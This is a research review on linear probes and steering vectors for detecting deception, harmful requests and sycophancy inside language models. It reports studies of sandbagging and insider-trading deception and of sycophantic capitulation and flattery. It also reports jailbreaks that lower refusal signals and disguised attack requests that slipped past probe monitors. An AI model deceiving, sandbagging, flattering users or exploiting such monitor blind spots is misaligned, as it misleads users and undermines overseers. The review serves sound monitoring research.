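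In one insider-trading dataset, the ordinary role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.706. Restricting it to 13 well-chosen components raised this to 0.929, almost as high as the 0.936 of a probe trained on insider trading. On sandbagging, 14 components raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.832, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging. The role-play examples therefore contained enough information to set the weights, as long as the probe excluded the misleading components, which included many that the ordinary probe relied on most.

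But the search used labelled examples of insider trading and sandbagging to choose the components, so a developer couldn't use it to find a kind of deception that no one has labelled. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no such labels. They asked a language model to describe each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and to rate how well the component would generalise. The 19 highest-rated components gave an AUROC of 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. This is promising for some kinds of deception, but the results come from one model and one training dataset.

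Both explanations are partly right, because ambiguous training data is only a problem if the model represents several things that the data fails to separate. If a model had a single direction for dishonesty, and nothing else varied with the labels, a probe trained on almost any reasonable dataset would find that direction. But the models studied here also represent what a role calls for, which kind of statement they are making, and perhaps whether they are deferring to an expert. A training set of typical lies doesn't separate these from dishonesty, so a probe trained on it could learn any of them.

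The explanations lead to different advice. Ying and colleagues recommend training a monitor on the most varied data possible, which makes sense if different kinds of deception share a direction and the data is needed to find it. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of deception matter most and building a probe for each, which makes more sense if the kinds have little in common. To choose between them, researchers could train a probe on a broad dataset in which truth and the expected answer vary independently, then test it on a kind of deception left out of the training data. If the probe worked about as well as one trained on the missing kind, one direction would be enough. If it failed, the model would probably represent that kind of deception separately, and developers would need examples of it to build a monitor for it.

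## Harm and refusal

Psychologists disagree about whether people judge every wrong by the harm they see in it or recognise several distinct kinds of wrong. A language model might represent harm as one direction if the first view is right, but would probably need several if the second is. Probes trained on different kinds of harm find similar directions, which fits the first view, though part of the similarity may come from the datasets. There is better evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

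### One scale of harm

In Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality, people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient, meaning whoever suffers the damage. The better the act fits, the more immoral it seems. People can apply the template without knowing what the act was. For example, someone who reads a sentence with a made-up verb, saying that a man deliberately "gished" a little girl and that she cried, will think he did something wrong.

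In this theory, harm is something people perceive, and it comes in degrees, from speeding, to theft, to murder. An immoral act also breaks a norm and arouses negative feelings. Perceiving harm in an act makes people think it is wrong, and believing an act is wrong makes them see harm in it. The theory can therefore explain moral disagreement without assuming that people have separate moral faculties. Someone who condemns an act that others find harmless may see a victim that the others don't, such as a future generation or an immortal soul.

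### Several kinds of wrong

Pluralist theories divide morality into kinds. Moral foundations theory, one of the best known, lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with liberty added later. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity bind groups together.

*An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts* (Landy and Bartels, 2017) tested whether ordinary people group wrongs in this way. It used a method from research on how people reason about animals. People who learn that robins have some property think sparrows are more likely than geese to have it, because they class robins and sparrows together. Similarly, if people expect someone who jumps a queue to insult the boss but not to watch deviant pornography, they probably class fairness with authority and not with purity.

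Landy and Bartels chose seven violations of each foundation, such as driving past an injured man on an empty road (care). They added seven rude acts and seven with no moral content. Then 372 people each judged 64 times how likely someone who had done one act was to do another. For each pair of categories, they averaged the judgments from the two orders, then used these averages to cluster the categories.

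Violations of care, fairness, authority and loyalty clustered with rudeness, in a group that Landy and Bartels tentatively named "propriety". Liberty and purity violations were separate from this group and from each other. Someone who had committed a fairness or authority violation seemed, on average, 57% likely to commit the other kind, compared with 35% for fairness and purity. After one purity violation, a second seemed only 36% likely, so purity may not be a single kind of wrong.

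In two further studies, people chose an answer that fitted this grouping over one that fitted moral foundations theory in 61% and 74% of cases. But some of purity's distance seems to reflect how rare the acts are. When Landy and Bartels subtracted how likely people thought each act was to begin with, six of eight comparisons involving liberty still clearly favoured their grouping, but only one of eight involving purity did.

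None of this is evidence against a single scale of harm. Landy and Bartels chose acts so that each foundation's violations were rated almost equally wrong on average, between 5.20 and 5.26 on a nine-point scale. This stopped people from grouping acts by severity, so the study could not detect a severity dimension. People may well use a scale to judge how bad an act is and categories to judge what else the person who did it might do.

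### A map of moral principles

Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, asked whether moral principles occupy regions of a similarity space, as Gärdenfors proposed for concepts in general. They surveyed 475 engineering students and kept 392, after removing those who failed attention checks, didn't understand the instructions or admitted to making too little effort. The students read ten short cases about technology, two for each of five principles:

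- cost-benefit: choose the option with the largest surplus of benefits over costs
- precaution: take reasonable measures against uncertain threats
- sustainability: don't deplete long-term resources
- autonomy: don't reduce people's freedom or self-government
- fairness: don't create unfair inequalities

The two cases for each principle had little else in common. For autonomy, one was about internet censorship in China and the other about a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from regulating fracking.

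Each student rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of cases on a seven-point scale and chose which principle should apply to each case. One group chose the principles first, and the other rated similarity first. Verheyen and Peterson averaged each group's ratings and subtracted the averages from 8 to get dissimilarities. They then used multidimensional scaling to place similar cases close together on a map.

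The two cases for each principle were close together in both groups, so students did not need to see the principles beforehand to group the cases this way. On a two-dimensional map, the autonomy and fairness cases were mixed together. A third dimension was needed to give each principle its own region, made up of the points nearest to its two cases. The misfit between distances and ratings was 0.088 in both groups, just under the 0.092 cut-off Verheyen and Peterson used to rule out random data.

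The map is better evidence about pairs of cases than about how the principles relate to one another. When Verheyen and Peterson used only one case per principle, most of the maps fitted no better than maps of shuffled ratings. The students also disagreed about which principles applied. The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case, but the share of students choosing it ranged from 46% to 86%, and only 9% chose the intended principle for all ten.

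The philosophers Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Gert-Jan Lokhorst had already criticised Peterson's earlier work on this idea because they considered judgments of moral similarity too subjective and loosely specified to produce a shared space. Shrader-Frechette argued that one person might compare cases by their risk of catastrophe and another by their fairness, so averaging their judgments would combine answers to different questions.

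Verheyen and Peterson reply that the averages were very stable, with a reliability of 0.99. They also fitted a model in which everyone shares one map but stretches its dimensions by different amounts, and no student's weights were close to zero. But a stable average doesn't require much agreement between individuals. If the ratings of any two people correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* people as

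*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

In the first group, the average correlation between students was 0.29, but with 173 students that was enough for a reliability of 0.99. With samples of 20 students, between 30% and 50% of the maps failed at least one statistical test. The critics were therefore largely right about individuals, even though the group had a common structure. A language model trained on text by millions of people might learn something like the group's structure, but a harm probe may depend on labels from a few annotators who weigh cases differently.

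Verheyen and Peterson also argue that no single principle could explain the ratings. If people asked only whether an act satisfied one rule, they would rate cases as either completely similar or completely different, but the students' ratings were less extreme. This argument counts against a yes-or-no rule but not against dyadic morality, because a graded scale of harm would also produce intermediate similarities.

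### What the two accounts predict

The predictions below are inferences from these psychologists' work. If harm is a single scale, the difference between average harmful and harmless activations should point in the same direction for every kind of harm, and worse requests should project further along that direction. A probe trained on scams should also detect harmful requests about weapons. If harm is a collection of distinct kinds, the direction should differ for each kind, and a probe trained on one kind should be poor at detecting others.

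A model could also combine the two. Suppose the difference for each kind of harm is **g** + **k**, where **g** is the same for all kinds and **k** is specific to one. If the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to **g** and to each other, the cosine between the directions for any two kinds is

|**g**|² / (|**g**|² + |**k**|²).

When **g** and **k** are equally long, this is 0.5. But the average of 55 such differences lies within 8 degrees of **g**, because the specific parts mostly cancel. A developer who trains on many kinds of harm could therefore find a good general direction, even though half the squared length of each difference is specific to one kind of harm. The general probe would pick up about 71% of the signal that a specialised probe would.

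Dyadic morality creates a further difficulty because harm depends on who does what to whom. A linear probe can easily require both an intention and a victim, as in Hampton's example of receiving stolen goods, but matching people to roles is harder. Suppose a request involves Alex and Sam. Let *x* be +1 if Alex is the vulnerable one and −1 if Sam is, and let *y* be +1 if Alex attacks Sam and −1 if Sam attacks Alex. The attack fits the dyadic template, with the vulnerable person as the victim, when *x* and *y* have opposite signs. As with a mismatch between belief and assertion, no weighted sum of *x* and *y* can get all four cases right.

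A linear probe could still succeed on a layer where the model already represents who is attacking whom. On an earlier layer, the probe might respond to words for violence and vulnerable people regardless of who the attacker is. Researchers could test this by swapping the roles while keeping the words the same. The experiments below compare whole categories of request instead.

### Directions for 55 kinds of harm

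In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each to detect one kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probes' weight vectors.

If the weights behaved like the differences **g** + **k**, that direction's share would be

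(55|**g**|² + |**k**|²) / (55|**g**|² + 55|**k**|²).

For this to reach 95%, the cosine between any two kinds must be about 0.95 or more. At first glance, this strongly supports a single harm direction.

But Shah and colleagues trained each probe on just ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Any difference in style or format between the harmful prompts and Alpaca would affect all 55 probes and look like a shared harm direction. The probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 on similar prompts to 0.65 on different datasets. They also responded to some words that had little to do with harm. At one layer, the weapons probe scored "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman" higher than "terrorism".

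When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, accuracy stayed high, so harmful prompts differed from safe ones along more than one direction. The new directions were also similar across kinds of harm, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of their squared length in every layer. This could mean that harm has several shared components, or that the two datasets differ in several ways.

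An exploratory study by Maruyama and Pace suggests that vocabulary can explain much of a probe's success. They tracked probes for seven kinds of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B, again with Alpaca prompts as the safe examples. The probes' AUROC was about 0.9 even near the start of training, before the model could have learned much about harm. When a language model reworded the test prompts, early AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. The directions for violence and several kinds of crime stayed close together throughout training, while the direction for privacy violations stayed further from them.

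These experiments used yes-or-no labels, so they did not test whether a harm direction measures severity. A fairer test of dyadic morality would pair harmful requests of each kind, rated by people for severity, with harmless requests on the same topic. If harm is one scale, a probe trained on one kind of harm should also rank requests involving other kinds by severity.

### One direction per domain

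In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) fitted a new direction for each domain and language they tested. Their results therefore show that a flat boundary can separate safe from unsafe prompts within a domain. Although their claim sounds stronger, the results don't show that finance, law and social media share a boundary.

For each English domain, Ermellino and colleagues trained a linear probe on 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the probe flags, and is at most 1. With Llama-3.2-3B, F1 was 0.99 for finance and 0.98 for law, but only about 0.80 to 0.83 for social media. It was lowest, at 0.75, for implicit hate speech, which avoids obviously offensive words. If half the test examples are unsafe, flagging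 everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result. They conclude that a single direction only partly captures subtle harms.

They also present an experiment as evidence that the direction causes the model's behaviour. They moved the activations of unsafe prompts against the probe's weights **w** and gave the results back to the same probe, which then labelled nearly all of them safe. But subtracting α**w**/|**w**| from an activation **x** changes the probe's weighted sum from **w** · **x** to

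**w** · **x** − α|**w**|.

A large enough α must therefore change the label, whether or not the model uses the direction. Moving the activation in a random direction hardly affects the label, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to **w**. Testing for a causal role would have required letting the model continue from the altered activation and examining what it wrote.

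### Judging a request and declining it

When Shah and colleagues examined the model's replies, they found that steering it away from their main harm direction reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%. But steering might have made the replies safer either by changing how the model classified the requests or by making it more likely to refuse.

Classifying a request as harmful is different from refusing it. A model can refuse a harmless question because its wording resembles a dangerous one, or answer a harmful question that it has correctly classified. Researchers first reported that refusal corresponds to a single direction, and later reported several.

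Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations on four kinds of request: harmful ones it refused, harmful ones it accepted, harmless ones it refused, and harmless ones it accepted. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request. At the first position, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the second by whether the model would refuse it.

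The difference between average activations at each point gives a direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Steering along either could make the model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

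The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because a direction that only favoured refusal words would also produce "No". When a reader of their online summary raised a similar point, the researchers agreed that the direction may elicit the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline. They still found a clear difference between the two directions, and *HARC* (2026) also treats them as separable.

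The distinction between harm and refusal matters for monitoring because the two coincide in most of the usual training examples. If a model refuses every harmful request in the training data and accepts every harmless one, harm and refusal are as hard to tell apart as the true and prescribed answers on Jayabahu's ally trials. A probe that had learned to detect refusal would miss harmful requests that the model was about to answer, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

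Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high. A detector they built from activations at the end of the request was 75% accurate in a Qwen2 model on harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. They also found that harmfulness directions varied more between kinds of harm than refusal directions did. Harm could therefore seem more unified in other experiments partly because their probes detect refusal.

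### Linear and nonlinear probes

If harm depends on interactions that the model hasn't yet computed, such as who is attacking whom, a nonlinear probe should do better than a linear one. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues tested this with polynomial probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025). A second-degree probe adds weighted products of two activation values to a linear probe's sum, a third-degree probe also adds products of three, and so on. The product *xy* would solve the problem of Alex and Sam.

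A full set of products would need far too many weights, so Oldfield and colleagues built the products from powers of projections. For example, (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² equals 4*xy*, so two squared projections can replace a product. They trained fifth-degree probes on WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The table gives F1 as a percentage, first on prompts held out from the training set and then on the separate test set.

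| Model | Linear, held out | Polynomial, held out | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

On the test set, the polynomial probes improved F1 by 0.04 to 1.35 points. Both kinds of probe scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on held-out prompts. In Qwen3, the polynomial probe's advantage shrank from nearly two points on held-out prompts to almost nothing on the test set, so the probe had probably learned patterns specific to the training data. Small neural networks of similar size did no better than the polynomial probes.

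The averages may hide larger differences. Oldfield and colleagues report that polynomial probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear ones for particular kinds of harm in some models, though the largest of many differences is partly due to chance. Harm may also involve interactions even though the overall gain was small. The model may have computed them before the layers that the researchers probed. And because the probes used the average activation over the tokens in a prompt, they could have missed interactions within individual tokens.

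Kramár and colleagues found much larger differences between linear and nonlinear probes when detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. They used a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 6.18% for a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and about 2.5% for the best nonlinear probes trained only on short prompts.

Most of the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes on long prompts comes from how they combine tokens. The linear probe missed 99.13% of attacks hidden in long prompts, while the nonlinear probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 3.03%. The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, so a harmful request of 1,000 tokens would contribute about 0.1% of the linear probe's average. The selected probe avoids this by keeping the highest-scoring stretch of text. Another nonlinear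 probe, which took a weighted average over the whole prompt, still missed 87.88% of the attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a linear probe that looked for the highest-scoring stretch of a prompt, using the maximum of a moving average of its scores. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 13.55% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.23% for the selected probe, and its weighted error rose to 8.63%. A single direction was therefore enough to detect the attacks but not to distinguish them reliably from harmless text. The nonlinear probe's extra layers may have helped it make that distinction, though it also weighted the tokens within each stretch differently.

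Changing the probe's training data worked about as well as changing its design. When Kramár and colleagues also trained the weighted-average probe on long prompts, it missed 1.34% of long attacks, down from 87.88%, and its weighted error was 2.38%. However, training cost 22 times as much.

No probe design performed well under every change in the data. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attack requests as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42% of these requests, only slightly fewer than the 48% missed by the simple linear probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the requests, missed 21%.

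## Sycophancy

AI researchers use "sycophancy" for at least three behaviours: giving up a correct answer when a user objects, echoing a user's opinion, and praising a user's work more than it deserves. Social psychologists treat agreement and flattery as different tactics with the same goal, so we might expect a language model to have a separate direction for each. Experiments support a separate direction for praise. Giving up a correct answer and echoing an opinion seem to share a direction in some models but not in others.

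### What the word covers

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with claims that can be checked, 30 covered open agreement with opinions, and 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or work.

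A model can do well on one kind of sycophancy and badly on another. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures behaviours such as validating users' feelings and accepting how they frame a problem.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing a correct answer after a user objects had the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but deferential language averaged only 0.21. Like the engineering students who compared moral cases, the experts often disagreed with one another, but their average was stable. The reliability of one expert's ratings was 0.18, which corresponds to 0.96 for the average of all 106 under the Spearman–Brown formula.

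Praise is especially hard to label. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that whether praise is excessive depends on the quality of the work and the user's expected ability, as well as the wording. By its measure, GPT-5.4 praised users excessively in 53.9% of moral reasoning tasks.

### Do people have one concept?

English dictionaries define sycophancy mainly as insincere flattery of powerful people for personal gain. The everyday concept is therefore closer to unearned praise than to changing an answer, which experts consider the clearest case of sycophancy.

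The psychologist E. E. Jones studied a broader category in *Ingratiation, a social psychological analysis* (1964), and distinguished flattery from opinion conformity, two ways to make someone like the ingratiator. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, opinion conformity works because people prefer those who think as they do, and it arouses less suspicion when mixed with disagreement on minor issues. Flattery works best on qualities for which the person wants approval but lacks confidence. An ingratiator therefore needs to know someone's opinions to conform to them, and their insecurities to flatter them.

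This research describes the tactics people use, but not how they group them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that most AI research doesn't examine how people perceive sycophancy either. An exception is *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), in which 877 people each read a conversation and rated the chatbot. The ratings formed three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. A single factor fitted significantly worse. But the three factors correlated at 0.44 to 0.58 in the confirmatory study, and a general factor accounted for about 61% of the variance in total scores.

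The general factor may partly reflect how the conversations were set up. In the second and third studies, the chatbots were instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Agreement and flattery therefore tended to occur together, which would make their ratings correlate even if people thought of them as unrelated. Asking people how similar different sycophantic acts are, as Verheyen and Peterson did for moral cases, would be a more direct method, but there seems to be no such study.

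### What this predicts

If sycophancy is a family of loosely related behaviours, each kind should have its own direction, and probes trained on one kind should work poorly on the others. This prediction is an inference from psychology, and there is little evidence that people group the behaviours this way.

Sycophancy is also relational, because it depends on what the user wants and what the model would otherwise have said. For a question with two possible answers, +1 and −1, let *c* be the answer the user favours, *k* the answer the model would otherwise give, and *y* the answer it gives. In sycophantic agreement, *y* equals *c* but not *k*, so (*c*, *k*, *y*) is either (1, −1, 1) or (−1, 1, −1). In genuine agreement, it is either (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1). The two points in each pair average to (0, 0, 0), so a linear probe can't separate the two kinds of agreement from *c*, *k* and *y*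 alone, just as it can't detect a lie from belief and assertion alone.

Sycophantic agreement becomes linearly separable once the model has made two comparisons. Let *a* be 1 if the answer matches the user's and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be 1 if the answer differs from the one the model would have given and 0 otherwise. Then *a* + *f* is 2 for sycophantic agreement and at most 1 in every other case, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. A linear probe should therefore fail to distinguish sycophantic agreement from other agreement in early layers and succeed in later ones.

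### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise with simple arithmetic and factual questions. For example, a user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, and the response might agree or disagree, with or without a compliment. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when no user had suggested an answer. For each behaviour, they took the difference of means between the examples that showed it and all the others.

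In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and probes separated the two almost perfectly. We would expect this order if the model first represents agreement and then compares the answer with facts it has stored. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2.

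Steering was also selective. The table shows how much steering changed the rate of the intended behaviour, and the most it changed the rate of either of the other two, in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Intended change | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
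| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These results could arise without a direction devoted to sycophancy. Suppose the model has one direction for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular one, equally long, for giving a false answer. Sycophantic agreement is (1, 1) and genuine agreement is (1, 0). If all four combinations are equally common, subtracting from each the average of the other three gives (2/3, 2/3) for sycophantic agreement and (2/3, −2/3) for genuine agreement. These two vectors are at right angles, which is close to what Vennemeyer and colleagues found.

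The same two directions would explain the selective steering. Adding (2/3, 2/3) pushes the model both to agree and to answer falsely. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement barely changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

The two kinds of agreement were less clearly separated on SYCON-Bench, in which users press a false assumption over several turns. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns when steered towards genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times it reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

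Vennemeyer and colleagues counted any exaggerated compliment as sycophantic, whether or not the praise was deserved, so their direction for sycophantic praise may detect effusive language. To detect excessive praise, a probe would also need information about the quality of the work, so that it could subtract the praise the work deserves from the praise the model gives.

### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in to a user on facts with giving in on opinions. The model first corrected a false claim (in factual conversations) or took a neutral position (in opinion conversations). The user then pushed back with one of ten stock phrases, and the model either held its position or gave in. Each probe was trained on one kind of conversation, and the table gives its AUROC on both.

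| Model | Training data | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The prediction of weak transfer holds for Llama but not for Gemma. The cosine between the steering vectors was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, consistent with the probe results. If the vectors combine shared and specific parts as in the earlier example of harm, the shared part makes up 84% of their squared length in Gemma. Both models learned from large amounts of human text, so the structure of the human concept alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Differences in their architectures, post-training or the particular responses they produced could all have contributed.

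Baez and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama. With one vector built from both kinds of example, they could get the rate as low as 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without spoiling too many responses. With a separate vector for each kind, they could get it as low as 9% and 7%. Part of this gain may come from having more settings to choose from, since they could adjust two strengths instead of one.

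### Sycophancy in attention heads

An attention head is a component of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for heads involved when a model gives up a correct answer. They asked small Gemma and Llama models factual questions and then objected with phrases such as "are you sure?"

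A linear probe on Gemma's activations after layer 15 detected giving in with 99.6% accuracy, but steering there with the probe's weights did not help. The share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned went from 40.7% to 41.2%. Steering a small set of middle-layer heads lowered that share to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Llama's share also fell to 42.7% when Genadi and colleagues steered the heads in random directions, so not all of its improvement came from the sycophancy directions.

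The probe may have had an easy task, since models that gave in often apologised first. With steering, a model could apologise without changing its answer. In one example, the steered Gemma still told the user they were "absolutely correct to question" it, then repeated its original, correct answer.

Genadi and colleagues also compared these directions with truth directions in the same heads. If giving in were an equal mixture of agreement and falsity, the cosine between the two directions would be about −0.7. The average was −0.22, though probe weights can point well away from the difference of class means. Steering towards truth made answers more accurate but didn't stop the model from changing them under pressure. Giving in therefore seems to involve more than a weak truth signal, which fits Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes were poor at detecting sycophantic lies.

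### Persona directions

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activation space for character traits such as sycophancy. Their automated method takes a description of a trait, elicits responses that show it and responses that don't, and computes the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. This difference is then used to monitor or steer the trait.

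A persona vector captures whatever differs between the two sets of responses. If the sycophantic responses both agree and flatter, the vector mixes the two, much as a probe trained on typical lies mixes the elements of a lie. Steering with it then can't reduce flattery without also reducing agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a similar reason why a single direction can steer "sycophancy" even if its parts are separate.

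Steering vectors can reduce sycophancy even if they weren't built from examples of it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) steered models with ready-made vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate. It measured sycophancy by how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the user's stated view on a philosophical question. On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the reduction that a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. However, random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, which makes that result less impressive.

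The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built sycophancy vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. In Gemma the cosines were zero or positive, so steering towards the skeptic did not move the activation away from sycophancy along the purpose-built direction, yet the model agreed less. Measured sycophancy can therefore fall even when a sycophancy monitor's reading does not.

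In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used roles to improve probes instead. They had Llama 3.2-3B play five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five blunt ones, such as a critic. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters varied most. They then trained probes on each test response's position along these directions.

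Five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters under ordinary probes. The probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, as one would expect if sycophancy is a family of behaviours. Persona coordinates improved transfer between the clusters, probably because they left out cues specific to each dataset. But the test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. With 22 examples, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the clusters need confirmation on more data.

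### Side effects of steering

Vennemeyer and colleagues checked for side effects only among their three behaviours. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then measured side effects on a wider range of behaviours, including sycophancy. They did not steer sycophancy itself.

The summary measure of side effects is the root mean square change across datasets outside the target behaviour. Social behaviours, which include sycophancy, brand bias and encouraging users to keep chatting, were among the most affected, whichever behaviour was steered. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Sycophancy consistently got worse when models were steered to answer harmful requests.

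This doesn't show that harmfulness and sycophancy share a direction, because a model that refuses less may go along with users more, whatever they ask. But it means that a developer who adjusts another behaviour should remeasure sycophancy afterwards, even if the two behaviours' directions are perpendicular.

### Is there a general direction for pleasing the user?

Different kinds of sycophancy might all draw on a broad tendency to please, with smaller parts specific to each. Gemma's directions for sycophancy about facts and about opinions are similar, which fits this view. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) also fits it. The paper prompted Gemma-2-9B to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A linear probe distinguished the three motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but the activations for all three differed from those for a neutral prompt mainly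 along a shared direction.

Neither part of that result is conclusive. The three prompts had different wording, which a probe could detect, and all of them made the model accommodating, which would produce a shared direction. Jain and colleagues also tested situations without these prompts, and probes still separated the motives with 96.7% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may be detecting regularities in how the situations were described.

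A general tendency to please should also make agreeable characters more sycophantic. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested this in 13 models and found a much stronger effect in some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, than in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. A shared direction also might not represent a tendency to please. Mahadik and Skapars found that coordinates built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy datasets. Deceptive characters don't necessarily want to please anyone, so the shared part may represent a departure from the model's usual role as an honest assistant.

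The strongest evidence against a general sycophancy direction comes from praise. If agreement and praise both came from a general tendency to please, their directions should have a clear positive cosine, even in a dataset that varies them independently. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a cosine near zero. But they had added the compliments to the responses, so the model was processing flattery it had not generated. A better test would use praise that a model produces on its own, with independent ratings of the user's work. Researchers could train a probe on both kinds of agreement and test whether it distinguishes excessive praise from equally warm praise that the work deserves.
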